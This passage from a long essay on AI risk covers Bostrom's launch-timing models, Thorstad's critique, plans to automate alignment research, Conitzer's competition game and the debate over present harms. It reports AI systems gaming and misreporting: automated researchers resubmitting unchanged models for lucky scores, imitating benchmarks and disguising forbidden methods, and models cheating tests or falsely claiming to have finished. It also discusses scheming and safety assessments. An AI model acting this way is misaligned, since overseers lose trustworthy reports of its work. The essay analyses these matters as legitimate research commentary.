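Many people would not gamble their lives on such an average. Bostrom observes that few would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan if tails meant dying at once. His later models account for this with a curve from health economics, on which 1,400 years of life are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. This makes the modelled people more cautious, though perhaps not as cautious as many real people are.

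Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die during it.

The rates are harder to correct because nobody has measured them. There is no agreed estimate of the chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone, let alone of how fast research is reducing that chance. In the table above, the choice between launching now and waiting nine years can depend on whether progress is 1% or 10% a year. Bostrom says that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

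### What a safer century is worth

Humanity might last for millions of years, so counting future generations seems to raise the stakes enormously. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this conclusion also depends on an assumption about how dangerous the future will be.

If each century of human life is worth *v* and the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, the chance of surviving this century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next as well is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the centuries gives humanity's future an expected value of v(1 − r)/r. This equals the value of four centuries if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1%.

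Now suppose somebody reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later risks unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v/r, which is this century's value plus everything that can be expected afterwards. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, and so is cutting it from 2% to 1%, because the starting level of risk cancels out. When the risk is high, cutting it is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, but the people saved will probably not survive long.

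Even a tenth or a thousandth of the value of a century of human life is a great deal, and Thorstad allows that some work on existential risk may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today. He disputes the claim that such work is astronomically more valuable than fighting poverty or disease. Assuming that later centuries will be more valuable is not enough to support that claim if the risk stays at 20% per century. Even if a century's value grew with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth only 4.5 times the value of the present century.

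The value of reducing risk becomes astronomical again if the danger is temporary. Under the "time of perils" hypothesis, humanity faces high risk for a few centuries and very low risk afterwards. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, in multiples of the present century's value, if the risk is 20% during the perilous period.

| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 perilous centuries | 10 perilous centuries | 20 perilous centuries |
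|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

So the danger has to end soon, and the risk afterwards has to be very low. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. He finds no detailed account of how humanity becoming wiser would reduce the risk so far or so quickly. The economic model behind the hope that richer societies will spend more on safety treats consumption as the source of danger, but the main worry is new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but a few colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

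### Would the danger stay low?

Thorstad deliberately sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils, for example by bringing civilisation under a single authority able to manage all the great risks. This gives believers in superintelligence as protection a possible answer to him. They also need that answer more than they may realise, because if an aligned superintelligence would not permanently lower the risk, aligning it safeguards much less of the future than they suppose.

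Existential risk would have to fall very far. Ord puts this century's risk at one in six, and a later risk of 0.1% per century would be about 170 times lower. That is only ten times his estimate of the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. The total risk from everything people might do to one another, with technology far beyond today's, would have to be less than one in a thousand per century.

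An aligned superintelligence could plausibly do a lot to protect against other catastrophes. It might detect a new disease early, design a vaccine quickly and help hostile governments reach agreements they could verify. But an aligned system does what its developers and users intend, and some of them may want to use it to win a war. If several countries had such systems, each might be safer from disease but in more danger from the others. The systems would also speed up the invention of new weapons. Thorstad argues more generally that if new technology is why risk is high today, more advanced technology should raise the risk further unless people change how they manage it.

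A single authority could avoid the rivalry, but everything would then depend on whoever controlled it. If it governed badly and nobody could remove it, it might permanently ruin humanity's prospects, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Anyone who counts on such an authority for protection has to include that possibility in the transition risk.

Bostrom's formula can be adapted to show how much transition risk is acceptable if superintelligence removes only part of the background risk. The adapted version uses yearly risks to humanity instead of individual death rates, and aims to make humanity last as long as possible. With a background risk of 1% a year and a transition risk that falls by 10% a year, the acceptable transition risk would be 9% if superintelligence removed the background risk completely, as in Binder's model. If it only halved the background risk, the limit would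 fall to 4.5%, and a system with an initial transition risk of 20% should be launched after about 15 years instead of eight. If it left the background risk unchanged, nobody should launch it for protection.

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no evidence yet on which of these is closest to the truth. A superintelligence may well reduce the risk of particular catastrophes. It is a much stronger claim that it would bring a lasting fall in total risk, which depends on politics as much as on intelligence.

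### More danger on the way

The AI systems that come before superintelligence could make the world more dangerous before anything makes it safer. Bostrom thinks that if the death rate changes sharply around the time AGI becomes possible, it is more likely to rise than to fall. For instance, specialised AI systems could spread the ability to make new and more lethal bioweapons, while new medicines would still have to go through long clinical trials. A system that helps one biologist design a treatment may also help another design a disease, which can spread by itself while the treatment has to be delivered to billions of people.

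He treats this as a reason to keep the pause short. In one of his scenarios, with AGI five years away and an initial risk of 80%, doubling the death rate cuts the recommended pause from 2.2 years to 1.3. The reasoning is sound for someone already in that position. If near-AGI systems raised the background risk in Binder's model from 0.1% to 1% a year, the acceptable transition risk would rise from 1% to 9%.

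The need for protection from the dangers of near-AGI systems is a poor reason to build them. AI companies would have caused the extra danger themselves, and could then cite it as grounds for launching AGI sooner. Bostrom's calculations for hurrying towards AGI hold the background death rate constant until launch, so they omit the chance that near-AGI systems will raise it. Moving faster might shorten the dangerous period, but it would also leave less time to prepare. Some of that preparation does not require superintelligence. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check what their customers order, and AI developers can restrict who uses their most capable biological tools.

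## Using AI to make AI safe

In Binder's and Bostrom's models, the best time to launch a superintelligence depends on how fast safety research lowers the transition risk. Many AI developers hope to speed up that research by having AI systems do most of it.

### The plan

In a March 2022 post on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, Jan Leike proposed using AI to make AI safe. He was then working on alignment at OpenAI. He thought people might never work out how to align a superintelligence on their own, but they might still manage to align a weaker system that was good at alignment research, which could then help with the rest.

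1. Researchers build an AI system that does alignment research about as well as they do, and satisfy themselves that they can trust it with the work.
2. Many copies of the system work alongside them on aligning a more capable successor.
3. The researchers weigh the evidence that the successor is safe. If the evidence is good enough, the successor joins the work.
4. They repeat the process, leaving more of the research to AI each time, until they can align a superintelligence.

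Leike was hopeful partly because AI systems can work quickly and in parallel, and partly because recognising a good idea is often easier than having one. OpenAI adopted the plan but acknowledged that nobody knew of an alignment solution that would keep working indefinitely as AI improved. In July 2023 it announced a "Superalignment" team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. According to the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), the team gave itself four years to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he still pursues the idea.

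In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues for building an aligned AI researcher before an aligned superintelligence. He argues that a researcher at the level of the best human experts should be no harder to build, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the researcher first and then have its help. This is a good reason to prefer Leike's route to building superintelligence directly, but it doesn't show that people can do either.

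The plan is fragile because the process has to be repeated. If each of ten handovers has a 95% chance of going well, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time. At 99% each, it succeeds about 90% of the time. Later systems might catch earlier mistakes, which would improve the odds, but a misaligned system would also help judge its successor.

### Research that experiments can check

Carlsmith takes seriously the danger that some AI systems might deliberately sabotage alignment research. He thinks that even without sabotage, people may struggle to tell good research from bad, and that the difficulty depends on the kind of research.

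Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating two kinds of safety research. One produces numbers, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer to please a user. The other resembles ordinary science, where researchers can run another experiment, test a prediction or check a proof. He is more worried about what he calls *conceptual research*, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include choosing an overall strategy, deciding which dangers to take seriously, and judging whether separate findings together make the case that a system is safe. Philosophers and futurists work this way, and they still disagree about most of their big questions.

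Carlsmith classifies research as conceptual by how others can judge it, not by how much imagination it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense because physicists could test its predictions.

He hopes that automating the research people can check would help them judge the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the system to reach the same results. If they could, that would be some evidence that people can get reliable work from an AI in a subject they don't understand. Such tests are harder to devise for philosophy, which has no agreed answers to compare against.

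Leike thinks a human-level automated alignment researcher is now "in sight". In *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026), he reports that Anthropic's model Claude writes almost all of his team's research code and can run standard experiments mostly by itself. He admits that the team made little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite working on them for much of 2025. He doesn't think this blocks the plan, because researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment, and decisions that need good taste take up only a small part of their time.

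Around November 2025, alignment managers at Anthropic said in an informal poll that they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If 75 people with the tools can do the work of 100 without them, each person's output has risen by a third. That would make the tools very useful assistants, but not replacements for the staff.

### Ten failures and 1,601 attempts

Newer systems have since done more of the work alone. Earlier in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, AI agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered a wider range of problems. Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain small open models, with about two to seven billion parameters, to misbehave less. Each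 run focused on one of ten failures.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | States under pressure what it has privately marked as false |
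| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal instead of what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five automated researchers worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model on a single chip for about half an hour and checked the score before trying again. Chen and colleagues did not let them copy the behaviour of a stronger model, so any improvement had to come from the method.

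Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the training had covered:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that rises from 40 to 70 out of 100 has gained 30 of the missing 60 points, or 50%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root. If a model closes half the gap on two benchmarks and makes no progress on a third, its ordinary average is 33%, but its geometric mean is zero. An automated researcher therefore couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest benchmark. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

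For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In conversations meant to provoke the bad behaviour, the retrained models did better in almost every test. But when an automated researcher optimised against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

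For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The participants had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The automated researchers beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the ability checks and scored above zero. The automated researchers were also much cheaper. Five of them would cost $128 for 6.4 hours, at about $4 an hour each for using Claude and excluding the cost of training the models. One person would cost $1,200 for eight hours at $150 an hour.

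But the people had only one attempt, while the automated researchers could see their scores and improve. An experienced researcher who learned that an idea had scored zero would normally change it. The automated researchers' result was also the best of roughly 150, and selecting the best favours lucky scores. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the top score would be about eight points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat this as a direct contest. They add that researchers at the leading companies might have had better ideas.

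They also gave some automated researchers a human idea to start from, and this made no clear difference. But all the automated researchers had begun by reading papers written by people, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are useless.

One experiment came closer to Leike's plan. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the early version had already received some alignment training, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

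Chen and colleagues then looked for cheating in all 1,601 runs and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the automated researcher resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten it built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden method. Some runs involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, through a lucky resubmission, and none supplied a reported result.

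These are low numbers, but the check could count only the cheating it detected, and Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed each case. Chen and colleagues also say their automated researchers were not trying very hard to avoid detection. One that tried harder might manipulate the evaluation itself.

They name two other ways the approach could fail. New or rare problems may have no benchmark, leaving automated researchers without a target. And some problems may appear only when a model works by itself for days. An automated researcher could do at most 96 half-hour training runs in 48 hours, but if each test took three days, it could do only ten in a month. Chen and colleagues propose research on all of these difficulties, including systems that would predict the next model's failures from those of earlier models.

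The blog version of the study has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but "well-characterized" describes the evidence better. AI systems can now do much of the work of reducing a problem when people have already identified it and found several good ways to measure it. Superintelligence, however, may bring problems that nobody has identified.

### Convincing but wrong

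In May 2026, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute set out a more basic objection in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They argue that even if the AIs doing the research are capable and are not *scheming* (secretly pursuing a hidden objective), the plan could still produce a safety assessment that persuades everyone and is badly wrong.

The assessment is an estimate of the chance that the next system is not scheming. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the system's answers in honesty tests, and judge how much it reveals, because giving the system dangerous powers and watching what it does would be unsafe. Experts can misjudge evidence for a long time. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, although they had no good evidence for it.

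Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes of AI researchers to be harder to find. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which discourages the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a system makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. At first they catch 74% of all errors. If training removes everything they catch, 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain. The system now makes fewer errors, but equally skilled reviewers would catch only about 35% of them.

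AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, and may produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. Bowkis and colleagues cite problems in existing systems. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

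Physicists gave up the aether after later experiments contradicted it, but researchers assessing a superintelligence could not rely on learning from failure, because the first clear sign that they were wrong might be a catastrophe. Tests on weaker systems help only if the results carry over to stronger ones. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Amodei expects problems to be particularly likely when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it can then do many more things, including hiding its actions.

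Leike agrees that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. But he argues that researchers could also understand the work of a human-level automated alignment researcher, because it would be in their own field. They would not have to judge a superintelligence directly. This argument is persuasive for the first automated researcher, but less so for its successors, whose work people would find harder to follow.

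Carlsmith replies that AI companies face many of the same difficulties when they automate other work. A company that wants AI to design medicines or plan products also needs to know when the AI's answers merely sound good, so there will be a lot of money for solving the problem. He concedes that a company can try again if flattering but bad advice ruins an attempt to make AI more capable, but may not get another chance after a bad safety assessment.

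Bowkis and colleagues want more research before anyone trusts the plan, including tests in which one team has an AI hide errors in research papers and another team looks for them. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* discusses its author's similar proposal to give safety researchers faulty work without telling them, which the author now thinks mostly doesn't work in its existing form. The post also warns that early success could make people complacent just as they hand more of the research over to AI. Chen and colleagues' success could have this effect, because it came on problems where mistakes are unusually easy to see.

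### Ten papers with the same flaw

A large body of research does not help much if it all depends on the same mistake. Suppose a new system is as likely to be scheming as honest, and ten papers each report a result that an honest system is three times as likely to produce. If the papers are independent, the chance that the system is scheming falls to about one in 59,000.

Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same assumption about how such systems work, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming system would produce the reassuring results as easily as an honest one. The overall chance of scheming is then about 9%, and more papers that rely on the same assumption could not lower it further. One equally strong paper that did not need the assumption would lower it to about 3%.

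Bowkis and colleagues think automated research is especially likely to have this problem, because copies of one model share their training and may share blind spots. Chen and colleagues' study shows some sign of this. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on better answers it had generated itself, and for power seeking, 95% belonged to one family of training techniques. The researchers got more novel methods when they asked for them. In the audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

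Safeguards can share weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance that all ten fail is still 10%, and nine of them add nothing. Real safeguards are probably somewhere in between. If one shared cause accounts for half of each safeguard's failures, the second safeguard lowers the risk from 10% to about 5.3%, and the other eight lower it only to about 5%.

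Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods against seven conditions in which a method might fail. Three of the methods fit easily into current training. Developers can train a model on people's ratings of its answers, on another AI's ratings, or under the supervision of a weaker model. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail in five of the seven conditions:

- AI makes an extreme or sudden jump in capability.
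- Models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- Training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour in many other areas.
- Judging work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Six of the seven methods could fail under the last of these conditions. The exception is a proposal for AI that explains the world without pursuing goals, but companies may reject it because such AI would probably be less capable for the foreseeable future.

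However, Dung and Mai find that debate between AI systems and direct work on a model's internal representations have mostly different weaknesses, so combining them might protect against most of the seven conditions, though nobody has shown that developers can do this. The study also relies on judgements rather than measurements, and its summary table and discussion disagree in places about two of the methods. It gives good reason to look for safeguards that differ from those already in use, even if some are less reliable individually, but it can't establish how likely the existing ones are to fail together.

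### Conitzer's "Hail Mary"

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026) objects to leaving AI safety entirely to AI. *Recursive self-improvement* means that an AI system builds a better one, which in turn builds a better one. In November 2026 he wrote that relying on automated alignment research to keep people safe during this process would be a "Hail Mary", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

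Conitzer reasons that people would still have to align the system they handed the research to. Everything would depend on that last piece of human work, and he doubts anyone could do it well without a clearer idea of what might happen next. In October he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead. The suggestions ranged from fixing computer security to preventing AI from taking over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the members were imagining very different futures.

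Carlsmith doesn't think using automated researchers has to mean handing the work over to them completely. People could keep evaluating the work and step in when they found a problem. Conitzer fears that the process may become too fast or too complicated for this, and that people would defer to the AI even if they formally made the final decision. He asks whether a judge deciding on bail would ever go against software that labels a defendant high-risk.

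Conitzer and Carlsmith disagree less than the phrase "Hail Mary" suggests. Conitzer thinks help from AI is a good idea, and that if somebody is going to start recursive self-improvement anyway, automated alignment research is better than nothing. Carlsmith thinks the plan could fail in many ways, and he also wants limits on the development of more capable AI. He supports trying very hard to make it work because he finds the alternatives no more comforting. He thinks it would be unwise to count on alignment being easy, on having plenty of time, or on governments agreeing to a long pause. Conitzer's objection is a strong argument against relying on automated alignment research, but it barely weakens the case for doing it.

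### Which research speeds up first

Even if AI can greatly speed up alignment research, it may do so too late. Bostrom's burst of safety progress would have to come after AI gains that ability and before somebody runs a system that could do catastrophic damage because alignment is not ready.

Carlsmith gives a reason to expect such an interval. An AI capable of escaping human control would probably also be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts, and would eventually need that ability to align its own successors. So somebody would probably have a useful system before anybody lost control of one. But we can't infer from this whether the interval would last years or weeks.

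Suppose 100 human researchers need a year to align the next system, and a company is six months from building it. If AI makes alignment research ten times as fast, the work takes about five weeks. If it also makes capability research ten times as fast, the company builds the system in less than three weeks, about half the time alignment needs. If the company kept capability research at its old speed, the alignment work would be done about 20 weeks before the system was built.

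AI may well speed up capability research more than alignment research. Companies can often see at once whether a change has improved a model's scores, but nobody can directly measure whether a superintelligence would be safe. There is also more money in making AI capable. METR has attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Chen and colleagues did not try to measure how much faster alignment research as a whole had become, and they expect it may improve more slowly than capability because useful feedback is harder to get.

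Carlsmith points out that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capability experiments, so researchers may be able to run more of them. Leike recognised in 2022 that a system useful for alignment might do even more to speed up AI progress. He thought companies would probably automate capability research anyway, so his plan would not change the overall speed much. He may be right, but then the plan cannot provide extra time either.

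Human judgement could also become the bottleneck. If a tenth of a year's work still requires people, making the rest ten times as fast reduces the total to about ten weeks, compared with about five if all of it sped up that much. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the human part would still take more than five weeks. Leike is probably right that decisions of taste take little of his team's time today, but their share will grow as AI speeds up everything else.

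### Do the developers rely on it?

Developers would be relying on automated alignment research if they expected it to succeed and so kept building more capable systems without slowing down.

The companies' statements are only weak evidence that they are relying on future AI to make AI safe. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher. A company can have such a target without relying on it, and the target doesn't show how much of the work would go to safety. Anthropic says that automating alignment research is becoming more important as AI begins to build itself, so that safety research can keep pace. This comes closer to reliance, because Anthropic is looking to automation for something that slowing AI development could also achieve.

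In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The change removed a promised fallback in case alignment research falls behind. Anthropic's condition suggests that it was responding to competition rather than relying on a future solution, but the public is left with the same risk.

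OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work later in 2026, after incidents with AI agents. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August and paused some other training for two weeks. Anthropic says in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

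These pauses show that the companies will sometimes give up speed for safety, since a company that relied entirely on future AI to solve its safety problems would have had no reason to stop. But the pauses came after something had gone wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues worry most about a failure that gives no useful warning. OpenAI has also reported that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, became harder to monitor, which is a bad sign for a plan that depends on people understanding what automated researchers are doing.

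Carlsmith anticipates that companies could use the plan as cover for dangerous development, and that talk of passing the problem to AI could make people complacent. This would be a form of mitigation deterrence. He thinks people should fight the misuse but still say so if the plan is good. He also wants developers to explain in detail what a responsible handover would involve, instead of just saying that the AIs will solve the problem. A company could go further and say in advance which results would make it stop.

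Competition makes that hard to promise, and Conitzer uses a simple game to work out when. Two companies each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A company that starts gains 1, but both companies then suffer an expected loss of 1.5 from the danger. If neither starts, both get 0. If only one starts, it gets −0.5 and the other gets −1.5.

Suppose first that a second project adds no danger, because the technology will either destroy everyone or be harmless whoever builds it. If both companies start, each gets −0.5. Each company is then better off doing whatever it expects its rival to do. Both would prefer that neither started, but each needs some assurance that the other will hold back.

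If the second project adds as much danger as the first, both companies get −2 when both start. Each company is then better off holding back whatever its rival does, so "they will do it anyway" doesn't justify starting. That argument works only if the extra danger harms a company less than joining benefits it. A company that is confident in automated alignment research will think its own project adds little danger. The plan could therefore weaken the case for a pause even in a company whose only stated reason for going ahead is competition.

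## The case for acting on present harms first

Leike, Carlsmith and Conitzer worry mainly about AI systems that nobody has built yet. Critics of that focus want governments and companies to deal first with the harm existing systems cause.

### Deepfakes and false debts

A sexual *deepfake* is a realistic AI-made image or video that falsely shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. In some of those countries, it happened to one child in 25.

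Interviewers questioned about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country, and researchers scaled the answers up to the whole population. One in 25 is about 40 children in a sample of 1,000, so given sampling error alone, the true share could be about 3 to 5%. The estimate may also be too low, because some children don't know about the images and others won't tell an interviewer.

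Organisations that look for abuse images online find far fewer, but their counts are rising quickly. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, identified 6,310 AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). An American hotline received about 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023 and more than 400,000 in 2025. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) gives two reasons for caution about that rise: better detection may explain part of it, and only about a tenth of the 2025 reports concerned people who had made, tried to make or possessed AI-generated abuse material.

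Automated decisions can also do harm on a large scale. From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used a system known as Robodebt to find welfare recipients it had overpaid. The system took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work and honestly claimed benefits for the other six. The system would have assumed she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she earned nothing, and she would have had to prove the resulting debt was false. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people in this way.

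Robodebt shows how an automated system can repeat one mistake hundreds of thousands of times. Its software did little more than divide by 26, so it hardly counts as AI, but a more sophisticated system might make mistakes that are harder for its victims to disprove.

### The argument for priority

Someone who wants to put such harms first can argue like this.

1. The harm is certain, because it is already happening.
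2. The victims are identifiable people.
3. Remedies exist.
4. People can check whether the remedies work, and drop those that don't.
5. So reducing present harms should come before preventing catastrophes that may never happen.

A certain harm can be much smaller than an uncertain one. Suppose a government can pay either for a programme that is sure to save 1,000 lives or for research to slightly lower the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people. The research would save more lives on average if it lowered the chance by more than one in eight million, but nobody can tell whether a given project lowers it by one in a million, one in a billion or not at all.

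This gives the critic an advantage, though a smaller one than the premise suggests. Deepfakes certainly hurt children, but a government choosing between programmes needs to know how many children a new law would protect, and that is much less certain.

Some present harms have identifiable victims, who have a special claim on whoever harmed them. To Vima's *UNICEF Warns 1 Million Children Exposed to AI Deepfakes* reports that Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, circulated semi-nude and sexually explicit images of women and children without their consent. The company owes those people something it doesn't yet owe anyone else. The victims of other present harms, such as emissions from data centres, are harder to trace.

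The fact that victims of present harms can be named is a better argument for compensation than for prevention. A law against deepfakes mostly protects children who are not victims yet, including some not yet born. Anyone who cares about those children can't dismiss the possible victims of a later catastrophe merely because nobody can name them, though they can still argue that the catastrophe is less likely.

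Another version of the premise is about whose suffering gets noticed. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy people in the global North who emphasise existential risk are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It gives misinformation in Kenya as an example of harm that AI could make worse. The complaint about who sets the agenda is fair, but people in poorer countries would also die in a global catastrophe, and they would have had the least say in the decisions that caused it.

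Iain Drennan, who directs WeProtect Global Alliance, an international group against the online abuse of children, says in its announcement *Experts unveil practical plan to end technology-facilitated child sexual abuse crisis* (2025) that "we already have the solutions". The announcement also warns that safeguards are failing to keep up. Both can be true if people are not using the solutions. UNICEF wants governments to criminalise creating or possessing AI-generated abuse material, developers to build in protections, and platforms to stop the images from spreading instead of removing them days later. Many countries lack even older protections. IBTimes UK reports that 37% of the 46 countries and territories assessed in East Asia and the Pacific had no clear law against online grooming. Writing such a law requires no new technology, which is a strong point in the critic's favour.

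Results are easier to check for some present harms than for others. Australian officials could have found Robodebt's error by comparing a few hundred of its debts with payslips. Abuse is harder to measure. Of 103 countries and areas studied, only 22 had representative surveys covering abuse both online and offline. Reports of abuse material in the Philippines fell by 62% from 2023 to 2025, but a fall in reports can mean less abuse or less detection, and livestreamed abuse remains a problem there.

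Defenders of work on catastrophic risk object that some dangers leave no chance to learn afterwards. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, argue that if superintelligence does threaten human survival, people probably get only one chance to respond correctly. They would have to act before they had the evidence critics want. A related principle is that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar* sums up this principle in its title. The paper replies to a *Nature* editorial that called for discussion of "actual risks" instead of AI doomsday.

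Having no second chance to avert a catastrophe is a good reason to prepare, but it also makes bad preparation harder to detect, a problem Bowkis and colleagues warn about in safety assessments. By contrast, a charity that wastes money on deepfake detection may find out within a year.

The argument for acting on present harms first is strong where an effective remedy is cheap and unused, but it doesn't show that every further dollar should go to present harms. Once a government has stopped making an obvious mistake, the next improvement usually costs more and helps fewer people, and at some point research on a larger danger may be a better use of the money. Brookings takes a similarly moderate position.

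### What the distraction claim needs to show

Critics often add that talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does today. Swoboda and colleagues turn this claim into an argument with two premises. The first is that such talk has four effects, and the second is that if it has those effects, it distracts people from present harm. They find most of the first premise unsupported.

| Claimed effect | Reply by Swoboda and colleagues |
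|---|---|
| More hype and investment in AI | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and push for self-regulation | Executives were powerful already, and those in tobacco and energy usually played risks down |
| Companies steer public discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence of this, and companies do react to present failures, as Google did when it withdrew a biased image generator |
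| Politicians concentrate on future AI | In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

The reply about ChatGPT is convincing, but Google's withdrawal of a faulty product is weak evidence of what its lobbyists discuss with ministers. The reconstruction also makes the critic's task too hard, because its first premise requires all four effects. If executives used talk of superintelligence to avoid rules on deepfakes, that would be a distraction even if it attracted no investment. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the paper does not come from a neutral party.

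Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For instance, someone concerned about present harms might want developers to remove bias and abusive language from their training data, while someone concerned about existential risk might think this would do nothing to help.

Calling a future catastrophe a "distraction" also assumes that it doesn't merit the attention it gets. Whether it does depends on how likely and preventable the catastrophe is, not just on whether other problems get less attention. People who disagree about the size of the danger will therefore keep disagreeing about whether it is a distraction, even if they agree on the figures. But the figures can still show whether present harms have lost attention, money or political effort because of the focus on future ones.

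### Attention

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on attention. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

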